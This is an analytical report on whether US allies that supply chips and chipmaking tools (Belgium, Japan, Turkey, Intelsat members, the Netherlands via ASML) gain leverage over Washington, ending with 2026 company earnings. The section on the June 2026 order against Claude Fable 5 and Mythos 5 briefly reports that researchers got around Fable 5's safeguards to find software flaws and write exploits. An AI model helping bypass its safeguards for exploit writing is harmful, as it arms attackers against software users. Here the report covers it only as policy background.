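Japanese firms overtook American ones in DRAM chips in the early 1980s. By the second half of the decade they had roughly three-quarters of the world market, and most American producers, including Intel, had stopped making DRAM. American firms complained that their Japanese rivals were selling below cost and that Japan's market was closed to them.

The United States and Japan signed a semiconductor agreement in September 1986. Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips below cost in the United States and elsewhere, and to help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan. Washington suspended its dumping cases in return, so Japan, unlike Belgium, did not have to wait for its reward. A confidential side letter mentioned the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. American officials treated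 this figure as a commitment, while Japanese officials considered it a hope they had only acknowledged.

In April 1987, before the five years had passed, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, citing continued dumping and a lack of progress on market access. He lifted some of the tariffs that year, and the rest stayed until 1991. The United States had written the complaint, decided that Japan was in breach and chosen the penalty. Japan could have retaliated, but it sold far more to the United States than it bought, so it had more exports at risk.

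The agreement also benefited Japanese chipmakers. As they held back production and demand recovered, memory prices rose sharply in 1988, and Japanese firms made large profits at the expense of American computer makers. This looks more like a cartel than a hold-up. But the high prices also gave Samsung, which had entered the DRAM market in 1983, a good opportunity to expand.

In 1989 the politician Shintaro Ishihara and the Sony chairman Akio Morita published *The Japan That Can Say No*. Ishihara claimed that American nuclear missiles could not be accurate without Japanese chips. He wrote that the military balance would change if Japan sold its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. The claim about dependence had some truth, since a Pentagon advisory board had warned in 1987 that American forces were coming to rely on foreign semiconductors.

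In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), Shintaro Ishihara greatly overestimated the leverage Japan gained from American dependence on its chips. Japan relied on the United States for its defence against the Soviet Union, so a threat to supply Moscow was not believable. Weapons also needed few chips compared with the civilian market, and the Pentagon could have stockpiled them or paid an American firm to make them at high cost. Washington had already begun to reduce its dependence in 1987, when it agreed to help fund Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers.

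Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and South Korea overtook Japan later in the decade. Japan's last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it. Japan's share of the whole semiconductor market fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth in 2019.

American policy probably explains only part of this decline. The agreement's price rules ended in 1991, when Japanese firms still led the memory market, and most of their losses came afterwards. The rules could have had a delayed effect, because Korean firms invested their early profits in later generations of chips. But Japanese firms also made mistakes. They kept making the very durable, expensive memory that mainframes needed while demand was moving to cheap personal computers. Many of these firms were divisions of large conglomerates and cut investment in downturns, when Samsung was building factories.

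The stronger yen also hurt Japanese chipmakers. It rose from about 240 to the dollar in September 1985 to about 120 at the end of 1987, which doubled the dollar cost of anything made in Japan. The exchange rate cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Japanese makers of chip materials and factory tools faced the same rate and remained world leaders.

The United States still needed DRAM, but it stopped needing Japan's, mostly because another ally, South Korea, learned to make it. In the chip example, this is a rise in *s*, the value of the leader's alternative, and it did not require American self-sufficiency. South Korea is now in the position that Japan once held.

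### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the development of the F-35 in 2002 and planned to buy 100 of the jets. Its government says it paid about $1.4 billion. Turkish firms made components including parts of the fuselage, landing gear and cockpit display. They were the only source of some parts, according to Defense News' *Some F-35 suppliers are having trouble delivering parts on schedule*. The Pentagon expected Turkish firms to earn more than $9 billion over the life of the programme.

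The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme on 17 July 2019, five days after Turkey received the first components of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the system's radar would collect information on how to detect the F-35. They said Turkey could not buy or operate the jet until it gave up the S-400.

Breaking Defense (2020), citing a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit, reported that by December 2019 the F-35 programme had found new suppliers for all 1,005 Turkish-made parts. The new suppliers of 15 key parts could not yet make them fast enough, and about 10% of all the new suppliers had never worked on the F-35. The airframe contractor told the auditors it would need more than a year to set up replacements, according to Turkish Minute.

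The Pentagon had planned to stop ordering F-35 parts from Turkish firms after March 2020 (Defense Mirror's *Turkey's F-35 Program Ouster*), but it kept buying them. A US official told GAO auditors that Turkish firms would keep delivering until about 2022, to avoid disruption and the extra cost of setting up new suppliers (BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit*). Turkish firms therefore got about two more years of business, but supplying the parts did not keep Turkey in the programme.

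Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, put the cost of moving the work out of Turkey at $500 million to $600 million. That was less than half of what Turkey had paid in, and little more than 0.1% of the programme's $428 billion cost. The true cost was probably higher, since the GAO did not know whether the new parts would be more expensive. Parts shortages also got worse, but they had been growing before Turkey's removal, from 875 parts a month in July 2018 to more than 8,000 in July 2019, Defense Mirror reported.

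Turkey lost much more. By the end of 2024 it had received neither the jets nor a refund. The first aircraft built for it had stayed in the United States for pilot training, and the US Air Force later bought eight jets intended for Turkey. Turkey had paid early for jets that were still on American soil when the dispute came. Its position resembled that of an ally that supplies chips now in return for later access to models on American computers.

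Turkey's purchase of Russian S-400 air defences is a good explanation for its removal from the F-35 programme. The United States had tried to keep Turkey in the programme and had offered to sell it American air defences instead. It also had strong commercial reasons to sell the jets, and did not invent the dispute to avoid delivering them. The removal was therefore not a hold-up in the strict sense, because Washington was not using Turkey's sunk investment to obtain a better price.

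Washington could threaten Turkey's sunk investment, but President Erdoğan took the Russian S-400 system anyway. The episode also shows how replaceable Turkey's parts were. If Turkey had been the only possible source of the engine, Washington would have had the same security worry, but acting on it would have grounded its own air force. It might then have settled for keeping the jets and the S-400 far apart.

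India also bought the S-400, with deliveries beginning in 2021, but the United States did not impose the sanctions that it had placed on Turkey's arms procurement agency in December 2020. Washington wanted India's help against China. The comparison is imperfect because India had no F-35s for the Russian radar to study, but it suggests that the leader's response to unwelcome behaviour depends partly on how much it needs the other country.

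### Intelsat's interim terms

In 1964 only the United States could build and launch communications satellites for a commercial network. But the network also needed foreign telephone systems, which state monopolies controlled in most countries. Those monopolies would have to build ground stations and route their calls through the satellites, and they could also continue to use undersea cables.

The interim agreements of August 1964 gave the United States, through a company called Comsat, a 61% share of ownership and votes. Western European countries took 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan took the remaining 8.5%. Later members could take up to 17% between them, which would reduce all existing shares in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. Comsat also managed the system. Important decisions required its votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members.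 The allies could delay an American proposal if most of them opposed it, but they could not pass one of their own without Comsat's votes.

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and set a target of having them in force a year later. This deadline was useful but weak, because the interim terms continued until the members agreed on new ones. Negotiations opened in Washington in February 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

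The new agreement tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped any one country's votes at 40%. Major decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares. Under the second rule, the United States could no longer block a nearly unanimous board. An international staff gradually took over management from Comsat. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

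Without the new rules, growth in foreign traffic would not have ended the US majority in Intelsat, because the old rules guaranteed it however little of the network the United States used. Washington gave up that guarantee because it wanted a single global system and the allies could have withheld traffic or built regional networks. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which proposes a similar structure for developing AI, concludes that Intelsat brought major benefits to both the United States and its allies compared with the United States acting alone.

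European governments were less satisfied with the industrial side, because their firms won only a small share of the satellite work. Intelsat bought mainly on quality and price, and American companies were ahead on both. When France and Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

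### Why some allies did better than others

How quickly the leader found alternatives explains much of how each ally fared. Turkey's parts took about three years to replace, and Turkey lost almost everything. Intelsat's members could not be replaced as long as Americans wanted to telephone them, and they obtained better terms. Belgium and Japan fit this explanation less well. Both became replaceable over roughly a decade, but Belgium got more of what it had bargained for than Japan did.

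Timing may explain that difference. Belgium reopened its terms in 1951, while the Congo was still the main source of uranium, and Intelsat's first agreement set a date for new negotiations. Japan's government did little to secure lasting concessions from the United States while its firms were strong, perhaps because few people in 1988 expected Japan to lose the memory chip market.

Reliable supply alone does not seem to have been enough to secure timely benefits in return. Belgium delivered its uranium reliably but waited eleven years for reactor technology, and a new American law was an obstacle for most of that time. Turkey suffered for its dealings with a hostile power, though such dealings were not decisive in any of the other cases. An ally that sold restricted chip tools to China today might run a similar risk.

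The United States also shared less when a technology had military value. In the same years that it gave allies more votes in Intelsat, a satellite communications network, it restricted their use of its rockets, which were closely related to its missiles. It shared reactor technology with Belgium but excluded weapons, and it removed Turkey from the F-35 program to protect the aircraft's secrets. Frontier AI models have both civilian and military uses. An American government that came to see them mainly as weapons would probably give allies much less than Intelsat's members received, even if it still needed their chips.

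## Disputes over chip tools and AI access from 2018 to 2026

The Netherlands and the United States have argued since 2018 over which machines ASML may sell to China. ASML is the standard example of a firm that controls a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that very few firms can perform and buyers can hardly avoid. The dispute is therefore some of the best recent evidence on whether an ally with a chokepoint can change American decisions. In June 2026 the United States also cut foreigners off from two of the most capable American AI models, so the allies briefly lost the kind of access they hope to get in return for their chips.

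### From one blocked sale to a series of controls

The dispute began with a single EUV machine that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had ordered. The Dutch government had licensed the export, but in 2018 American officials began lobbying it to reverse its decision, according to the Institute for European Policymaking's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019, and SMIC never received the machine.

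Washington then turned to the older DUV generation. In October 2022 it restricted 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to adopt similar controls. President Biden raised immersion DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023. Later that month the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding. The Washington think tank CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* noted that some of the Dutch changes might never become public, because a government can start refusing licences by default without changing any published rule. Secrecy may have spared the Dutch an open quarrel with China, but it left them with no public text to cite if Washington later asked for more.

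Washington asked for more. The controls that followed depended on a machine's overlay, a measure of how precisely it places each new pattern on top of the last (lower is better). The table uses the chronology in Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* (2026), an interview study of these negotiations.

| Date | Government | Control | ASML machines affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Licence for immersion DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
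| October 2023 | United States | Licence for machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer makes advanced chips | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Its own licence for machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools | Machines re-exported from third countries |

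American export controls normally apply to a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25% for goods going to China. In October 2023 Washington lowered this threshold to zero for ASML's less advanced immersion machines, so one controlled American component was enough to bring a Dutch machine under American law.

The Netherlands ended this arrangement in September 2024 by requiring its own licence for the same machines, after which the American requirement no longer applied. In incomplete-contract terms, the Dutch government recovered the right to decide on each sale, but only by adopting the rule Washington had chosen. The change did not make it easier for Chinese chipmakers to buy the machines, though it let the Dutch interpret the rule themselves in doubtful cases.

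A company can avoid an export rule that covers American parts by removing those parts, but the foreign direct product rule is harder to avoid because it applies even to goods without them. In December 2024 the United States applied this rule to chipmaking tools but exempted direct exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had suitable controls of their own.

### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

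Dylan, who publishes under a first name only, is a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard and previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. The study draws on interviews with an unstated number of unnamed senior former officials of the American and Dutch governments. It previews a longer paper that does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Dylan treats ASML as the most favourable case for a smaller country, reasoning that if even ASML provides little leverage, other chokepoints will provide less. The interviews produced three sets of coded answers: whether each person thought the Netherlands would have imposed the DUV controls at the same time without American pressure, the sources of Dutch leverage that interviewees identified, and every reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule mentioned at least once in a transcript.

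The interviews supported the view that the Netherlands would not have imposed export controls when it did without American pressure. The two governments wanted different things. Dutch policy had concentrated on reducing reliance on Chinese imports, and export controls were expensive for a country whose largest technology company sold many of its DUV machines to China.

The allies appear to have got a good deal. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, at particular cost to Lam Research. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said in October 2022 that allies had wanted America to have "skin in the game", and he described the controls as a down payment. The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese firms make up for their lack of EUV.

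ASML also gained time. The first Dutch controls came five months after the understanding, and the government then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the American extension of jurisdiction helped the Dutch, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had left them no choice.

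Interviewees on both sides recognised ASML's importance. They also credited a small group of Dutch officials with technical expertise, the government's habit of negotiating jointly with the company, and the personal attention of Rutte and his national security adviser, Geoffrey van Leeuwen.

Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML gave the Netherlands little leverage on its own. The United States would have restricted its own firms only if it expected this to slow Chinese chipmaking. The governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. The Dutch revoked the licences for two of the most advanced DUV models in January 2024, soon after American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, a number that had surprised the Dutch government too. Some of the apparent Dutch leverage may have been ASML selling as much as it could before the deadline.

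Several former American officials regretted that they had not pushed harder or faster. They could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". The main reason they gave for the delay was Biden's commitment to alliances. Some had also worried that allies would respond by designing American components out of their products. None of the former American officials cited the risk of Dutch retaliation.

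Dylan argues that ASML depends on the United States at almost every stage. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The light source and some of ASML's inspection tools come from California, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The machines also contain chips designed by American companies. If the Dutch government stopped EUV deliveries, the US government could cut off parts and also extend the dispute to finance or defence.

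ASML accepted these ties long before Washington used export rules in this way. For example, it bought the American lithography firm Silicon Valley Group in 2001. Redesigning an EUV machine to avoid American technology would now take many years, if it is possible at all. American influence over ASML's Chinese sales therefore rests partly on investments that ASML cannot undo, which resembles the political hold-up that Carnegie described.

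### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan uses this case to derive three conditions that a middle power must meet to have real leverage. It must control something that the leading power cannot easily replace. Cutting off that input must harm the leading power more than the middle power. The middle power must also be able to withstand retaliation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute lasts.

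The Netherlands is clearly hard to replace as a supplier. It is uncertain whether the United States would lose more than the Netherlands from a stoppage. The damage to American AI could easily exceed ASML's revenue, but the Dutch economy is so much smaller that a lower loss could hurt it more. The Netherlands probably could not withstand American retaliation, since it relies on the United States for its defence.

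The condition about relative losses seems too strict, because an ally that would lose more than the leader from a stoppage can still have leverage. Suppose the leader would lose 100 from a stoppage and the ally would lose 120, and the leader would lose 5 by granting the concession the ally wants. If the leader sees a 10% chance that the ally will stop deliveries, its expected loss is 10, and it does better to concede. At 4%, its expected loss would be 4, and it would refuse. The ally's leverage therefore depends on how likely the leader thinks a stoppage is, and the former American officials apparently put the probability close to zero.

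This also explains why Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) reach a different conclusion in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, where they argue that ASML's technology gives Europe great leverage. They are right that the United States depends on ASML, but judging by the interviews, American officials never seem to have expected anyone to exploit that dependence.

Retrospective interviews are weak evidence on that point, however. Former officials know that the Dutch never stopped deliveries, so in hindsight the danger can seem never to have been worth considering. They also have reasons to describe their motives favourably. A former Biden official would probably rather say that the administration held back out of respect for allies than out of fear of them. A former Dutch official might exaggerate American pressure, because it excuses both ASML's losses and the offence to China.

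The study lists reasons that came up at least once but does not show how much each one mattered. The officials' silence about retaliation would be stronger evidence if Dylan had asked all of them about it directly, but the study does not make clear whether that happened. The people who agreed to talk may also differ from those who did not.

The finding is more believable because Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has publicly given the same account, saying that the administration preferred working with allies to coercing them. The explanation also fits the theory, since a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would wreck the threatening country's own best company. But the worry that allies would design out American parts was also a worry about how they would react, and it gave them some long-term influence even if nobody expected a sudden stoppage.

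If the interviews are right, American restraint toward the Netherlands came mostly from one administration's view of alliances. ASML did not produce that restraint and could not preserve it when American politics changed.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's experience was similar to the Dutch one. It joined the January 2023 understanding and in July 2023 imposed controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. It kept its own licensing system and was exempt from the December 2024 rule for direct exports. Japan and the Netherlands also kept a commercial advantage. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that both let their companies service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which American toolmakers may not do.

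A study of allies' legal powers that The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted argues that the existing multilateral system is too slow and inflexible for chip export controls, and that American strategy depends on what allies can do outside that system. Japan would be particularly hard to police from abroad because it has many firms in many steps of chipmaking.

South Korea and Taiwan received no exemption in December 2024. South Korea's exposure came mainly from the large memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix had built in China, which need a steady supply of American tools. In October 2023, Washington gave these plants open-ended permission to receive tools. It announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw that permission, and then granted approval for 2026 only. The plants cannot move, and their owners must now ask again each year. This is closer to textbook hold-up than anything in the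 ASML dispute, although American officials justified the withdrawal as closing a loophole, and the Korean firms had invested in China, not the United States.

Taiwan was the first to be affected by the foreign direct product rule. In 2020 Washington used the rule to stop foreign factories that relied on American tools from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC complied, although Huawei had provided about a seventh of its revenue the year before. TSMC soon replaced the lost orders, which shows how much a strong outside option reduces the harm of complying with such a demand.

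Nobody seems to have published comparable interviews with Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese negotiators, so it is hard to tell whether American officials worried more about retaliation from Japan or South Korea than from the Netherlands.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both houses of Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* to make allied controls as strict as American ones. The Senate version, as introduced, would require the Commerce and State departments to list the relevant tools and Chinese facilities within 60 days and start negotiating with allies at once. By day 150 they would have to certify, for each supplier country, either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially harm American security.

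If diplomacy fails, the Commerce Department must bring the ally's exports under American control. It can regulate the machines directly or restrict the use of essential components in them. The departments can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is already taking concrete steps to comply.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gave officials less discretion. As introduced, it required American controls on every ally that had not fully complied by the deadline, whether or not the delay harmed security. It defined servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training. It would expire after five years.

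Under both versions, the United States may lift its own controls if an ally adopts equivalent ones, but it must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has since weakened its controls. The Senate text recommends "positive incentives" for allies but does not specify any. An ally that complied would certainly lose Chinese sales, while its reward would depend on later American decisions.

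Writing the demand into law also makes U.S. negotiators more credible, because Congress has taken away their freedom to give in. Biden's officials could have traded a concession on ASML for something else, but officials bound by a statutory deadline have less to trade. ChinaTalk notes that no later administration could reverse the controls on its own.

The bill's supporters have a reasonable argument about fairness, since American firms already gave up the servicing work that ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. Chinese factories can keep producing advanced chips as long as somebody maintains their tools. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said when it approved the bill on 22 April that China could not make its own chips without such machines and parts (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). In October, ASML's finance chief,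 Roger Dassen, responded to this kind of argument by saying that the restrictions would make China develop competing tools sooner.

The MATCH Act's costs would fall mostly on allied firms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, an amendment removed a China-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which an American firm also makes. The only category still under such a ban was immersion lithography, and only ASML and Nikon make those machines. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

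Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers fare better. Both versions of the bill exempt existing factories in China owned by companies based outside the country, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Allied suppliers therefore have different interests in the bill, which would make a joint response harder to organise.

The Dutch government first lobbied quietly. Ministers went to Washington twice in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was irritated after his June talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The government's tone hardened in November, as the bill's sponsors tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Support in Washington had grown after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive that was unrelated to the Netherlands. The Dutch foreign ministry's objection to American rules that apply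 outside the United States became public on 18 November. The ministry called such rules "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A week later the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill. He and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, issued a joint declaration reaffirming their consultations on export controls, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper that often publicises disputes among Western countries, but other outlets also reported Berendsen's remarks. The visit mildly reminded Washington that China was also a customer of the Netherlands, though the Dutch did not offer to relax existing controls. It may also have confirmed some American suspicions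 about Dutch reliability.

On 26 November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", and that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Parliament then wrote directly to Congress, an unusual step that a broad majority had voted for. In the letter, it warned that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion, according to Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*.

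Other European governments supported the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on controls and not impose them on each other. France's trade minister said that every EU instrument remained available but that France would not act on impulse. European backing has so far consisted of statements, but it could help with Dylan's condition about withstanding retaliation, because the EU has a much larger market than the Netherlands and can retaliate with its own tariffs.

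The Dutch cabinet sent its own letter to Congress in early December. When journalists asked Prime Minister Rob Jetten whether he would use ASML's position as leverage, he declined to answer but ruled nothing out (Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*). This was the closest the government came to making a threat, and it was vague enough for Congress to ignore.

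On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the MATCH Act in the defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act had changed little, though its ban on servicing restricted tools had become a requirement to seek American permission, which Eastland calls a small win for equipment makers. Dutch pressure may have contributed to this change, but companies lobbied too, and the change will help equipment makers little if officials routinely refuse licences. As of 5 December Congress had not passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

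### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, export controls also restricted access to AI models, for the first known time. On 12 June, the American AI company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

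The order made no exception for allies, so Dutch lithography engineers and Korean memory designers lost access on the same terms as users in hostile states. Six months earlier, Japan and South Korea had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which included a promise to "endeavor" to provide access to trusted partners. The Netherlands apparently signed while the order was still in force, since NL Times reported Sjoerdsma's talks in Washington on 24 June.

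Security seems to have been the real motive for the US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that make it suitable for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them search software for flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that most of its models could find the same vulnerability, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Washington exercised residual control rights in a situation that no agreement covered, but this was not hold-up because it asked the allies for nothing.

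Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and so shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that firms whose software called the affected models could face interruptions even if all their staff were American.

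Access came back in stages, starting with Americans. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). General users had been without it for just under three weeks. Anthropic was still working to give more organisations access to Mythos 5 and hoped to include foreign ones.

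Anthropic and the US government settled the terms of the return between themselves. The company blocked most uses of the Amazon technique and agreed to look proactively for security risks and share information about misuse. It also agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release (Fortune, 2026) and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of attacks on safeguards. No foreign government gained a right to notice, consultation or appeal. Earlier federal testing might help allied users by preventing another sudden shutdown, but it also gives the US government more opportunity to decide who may use a model before anyone abroad relies on it.

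There seems to be no public record of any supplier state using its chips as leverage to regain access. This is weak evidence about allied leverage, because the allies had little reason to try. The suspension was short, other strong models remained available, and American companies wanted the same outcome. A longer ban on all the best models would have been a better test.

Even in that case, timing would have been a problem for the allies. The United States can end access to a model in one evening, but halting lithography deliveries would take months to reduce even the supply of new chips. An ally that had rebuilt its hospitals or factories around a foreign model could suffer serious harm well before its countermeasure had any effect.

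The harm to American users probably helped keep the suspension short. If AI companies learn to verify nationality reliably, a later order could exclude only foreigners, and the government would face much less domestic pressure to lift it. Better identity checks would also help the government exempt allies, so their effect would depend on how it used them.

Later in the summer, the United States made a more direct demand, sending its partners a letter that told them to choose between American and Chinese initiatives, according to reports in August 2026. This choice could affect a country's wider technological ties, not only the particular machines and buyers covered by the export controls. An ally that chose the American side would strengthen its claim to be a "trusted partner" but weaken its outside option.

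## What trade deals and company accounts show about who is paid and when

Allied companies are mostly rewarded as they contribute, whereas the worry about hold-up assumes that suppliers are rewarded later. The companies earned very large profits in the third quarter of 2026, and some of their customers are paying deposits years before delivery. Their governments also receive taxes and jobs at once, but much of what those governments hope to get from the United States has no set date.

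### What the companies earn now

| Company | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Operating margin | Operating margin a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASML | €11.7 billion | 44% | 33% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 59% | 51% |
| SK Hynix | 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) | 80% | 47% |
| Samsung's chip division | 147.1 trillion won (about $110 billion) | 72% | 21% |

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. The 2026 figures come from RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026), Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026), Mathur's *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (2026), and an SK Hynix results release (2026).

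SK Hynix's revenue rose by about 80 trillion won in a year and its operating profit by about 72 trillion, so roughly 90% of the extra revenue was profit. Most of the increase must have come from higher prices, because costs would have risen much more if the company had simply made more memory. Samsung's memory revenue rose by 427%, and 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* that memory prices rose for every type of use.

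The shortage almost certainly gave memory makers a larger share of the gains from AI hardware. It is hard to tell how much larger, because nobody outside the American cloud companies knows what the memory is worth to them. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix told investors customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. If that is right, some buyers would have paid more. Some buyers are also using HBM stacks with fewer layers, which lets them build more processors from the same supply.

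SK Hynix's profit margin is nearly twice ASML's, even though ASML has no competitor in EUV and SK Hynix competes with Samsung and Micron. ASML's margin is lower partly because it buys in many of its parts, but SK Hynix's margin also rose more over the year, by 33 percentage points compared with 12 for ASML. In 2026, a shortage seems to have raised a supplier's profits more than a monopoly did. Shortages end, but Samsung expects the market to stay tight until 2028 and SK Hynix until 2030. Both have an interest in persuading investors that the shortage will last.

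The memory makers are using the shortage to get better contracts. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers, typically for five years, which cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Prices can move with the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) adds that deals under discussion with existing customers would take up the rest of its DRAM and HBM output until 2029. Samsung has contracts for all its 2027 HBM and wants long-term agreements for 60% to 70% of its capacity until 2030, according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026).

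The deposits and price range in these contracts are close to the remedies that economists recommend against hold-up, since a deposit is a payment in advance and a price range limits later haggling. In earlier memory downturns, though, buyers often got suppliers to relax such agreements. Without knowing the price range or the size of the deposits, it is hard to predict how well these contracts would survive a fall in demand.

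The equipment makers are also doing well. ASML's free cash flow in the quarter was €11.4 billion, up from €0.2 billion a year earlier (Hargreaves Lansdown, *ASML (Q3 Results)*, 2026). That is more than twice its net income, probably partly because customers make down payments on machines. Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030 (IBTimes Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). Tokyo Electron's revenue rose by 37% to $5.87 billion (Finanzen.net, *Tokyo Electron*, 2026), and the company expects operating profit for the financial year to grow by nearly 90% (Chiang, *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*, 2026).

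Profits on this scale pay for plants quickly. Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won in chips in 2026, and its chip division earned more than that in the third quarter alone. A supplier this profitable has little to fear from AI replacing its existing plants, because it has probably recovered their cost. Its new investments are less safe, because a factory takes several years to build and has to earn its return in the 2030s, after most of today's contracts have expired.

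### The company's return and the state's

Only part of a company's profit benefits its home country. South Korea taxes its largest companies' profits at roughly 25%, before investment credits, so SK Hynix's operating profit for that quarter could bring the state up to about 20 trillion won. The company also plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders, many of them foreign, for 2026. Foreign investors own most of TSMC's shares. The boom has also hurt some Koreans, since Samsung's phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion won as component costs rose.

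The national gains are still large. Taiwan's economy ministry expects growth of more than 12% in 2026, and exports in the first ten months rose 47.7% to $758 billion, according to *美232半導體關稅* (2026) on the United Daily News website (聯合新聞網). South Korea's trade surplus with the United States reached $102.3 billion by October, more than double the total for 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now*.

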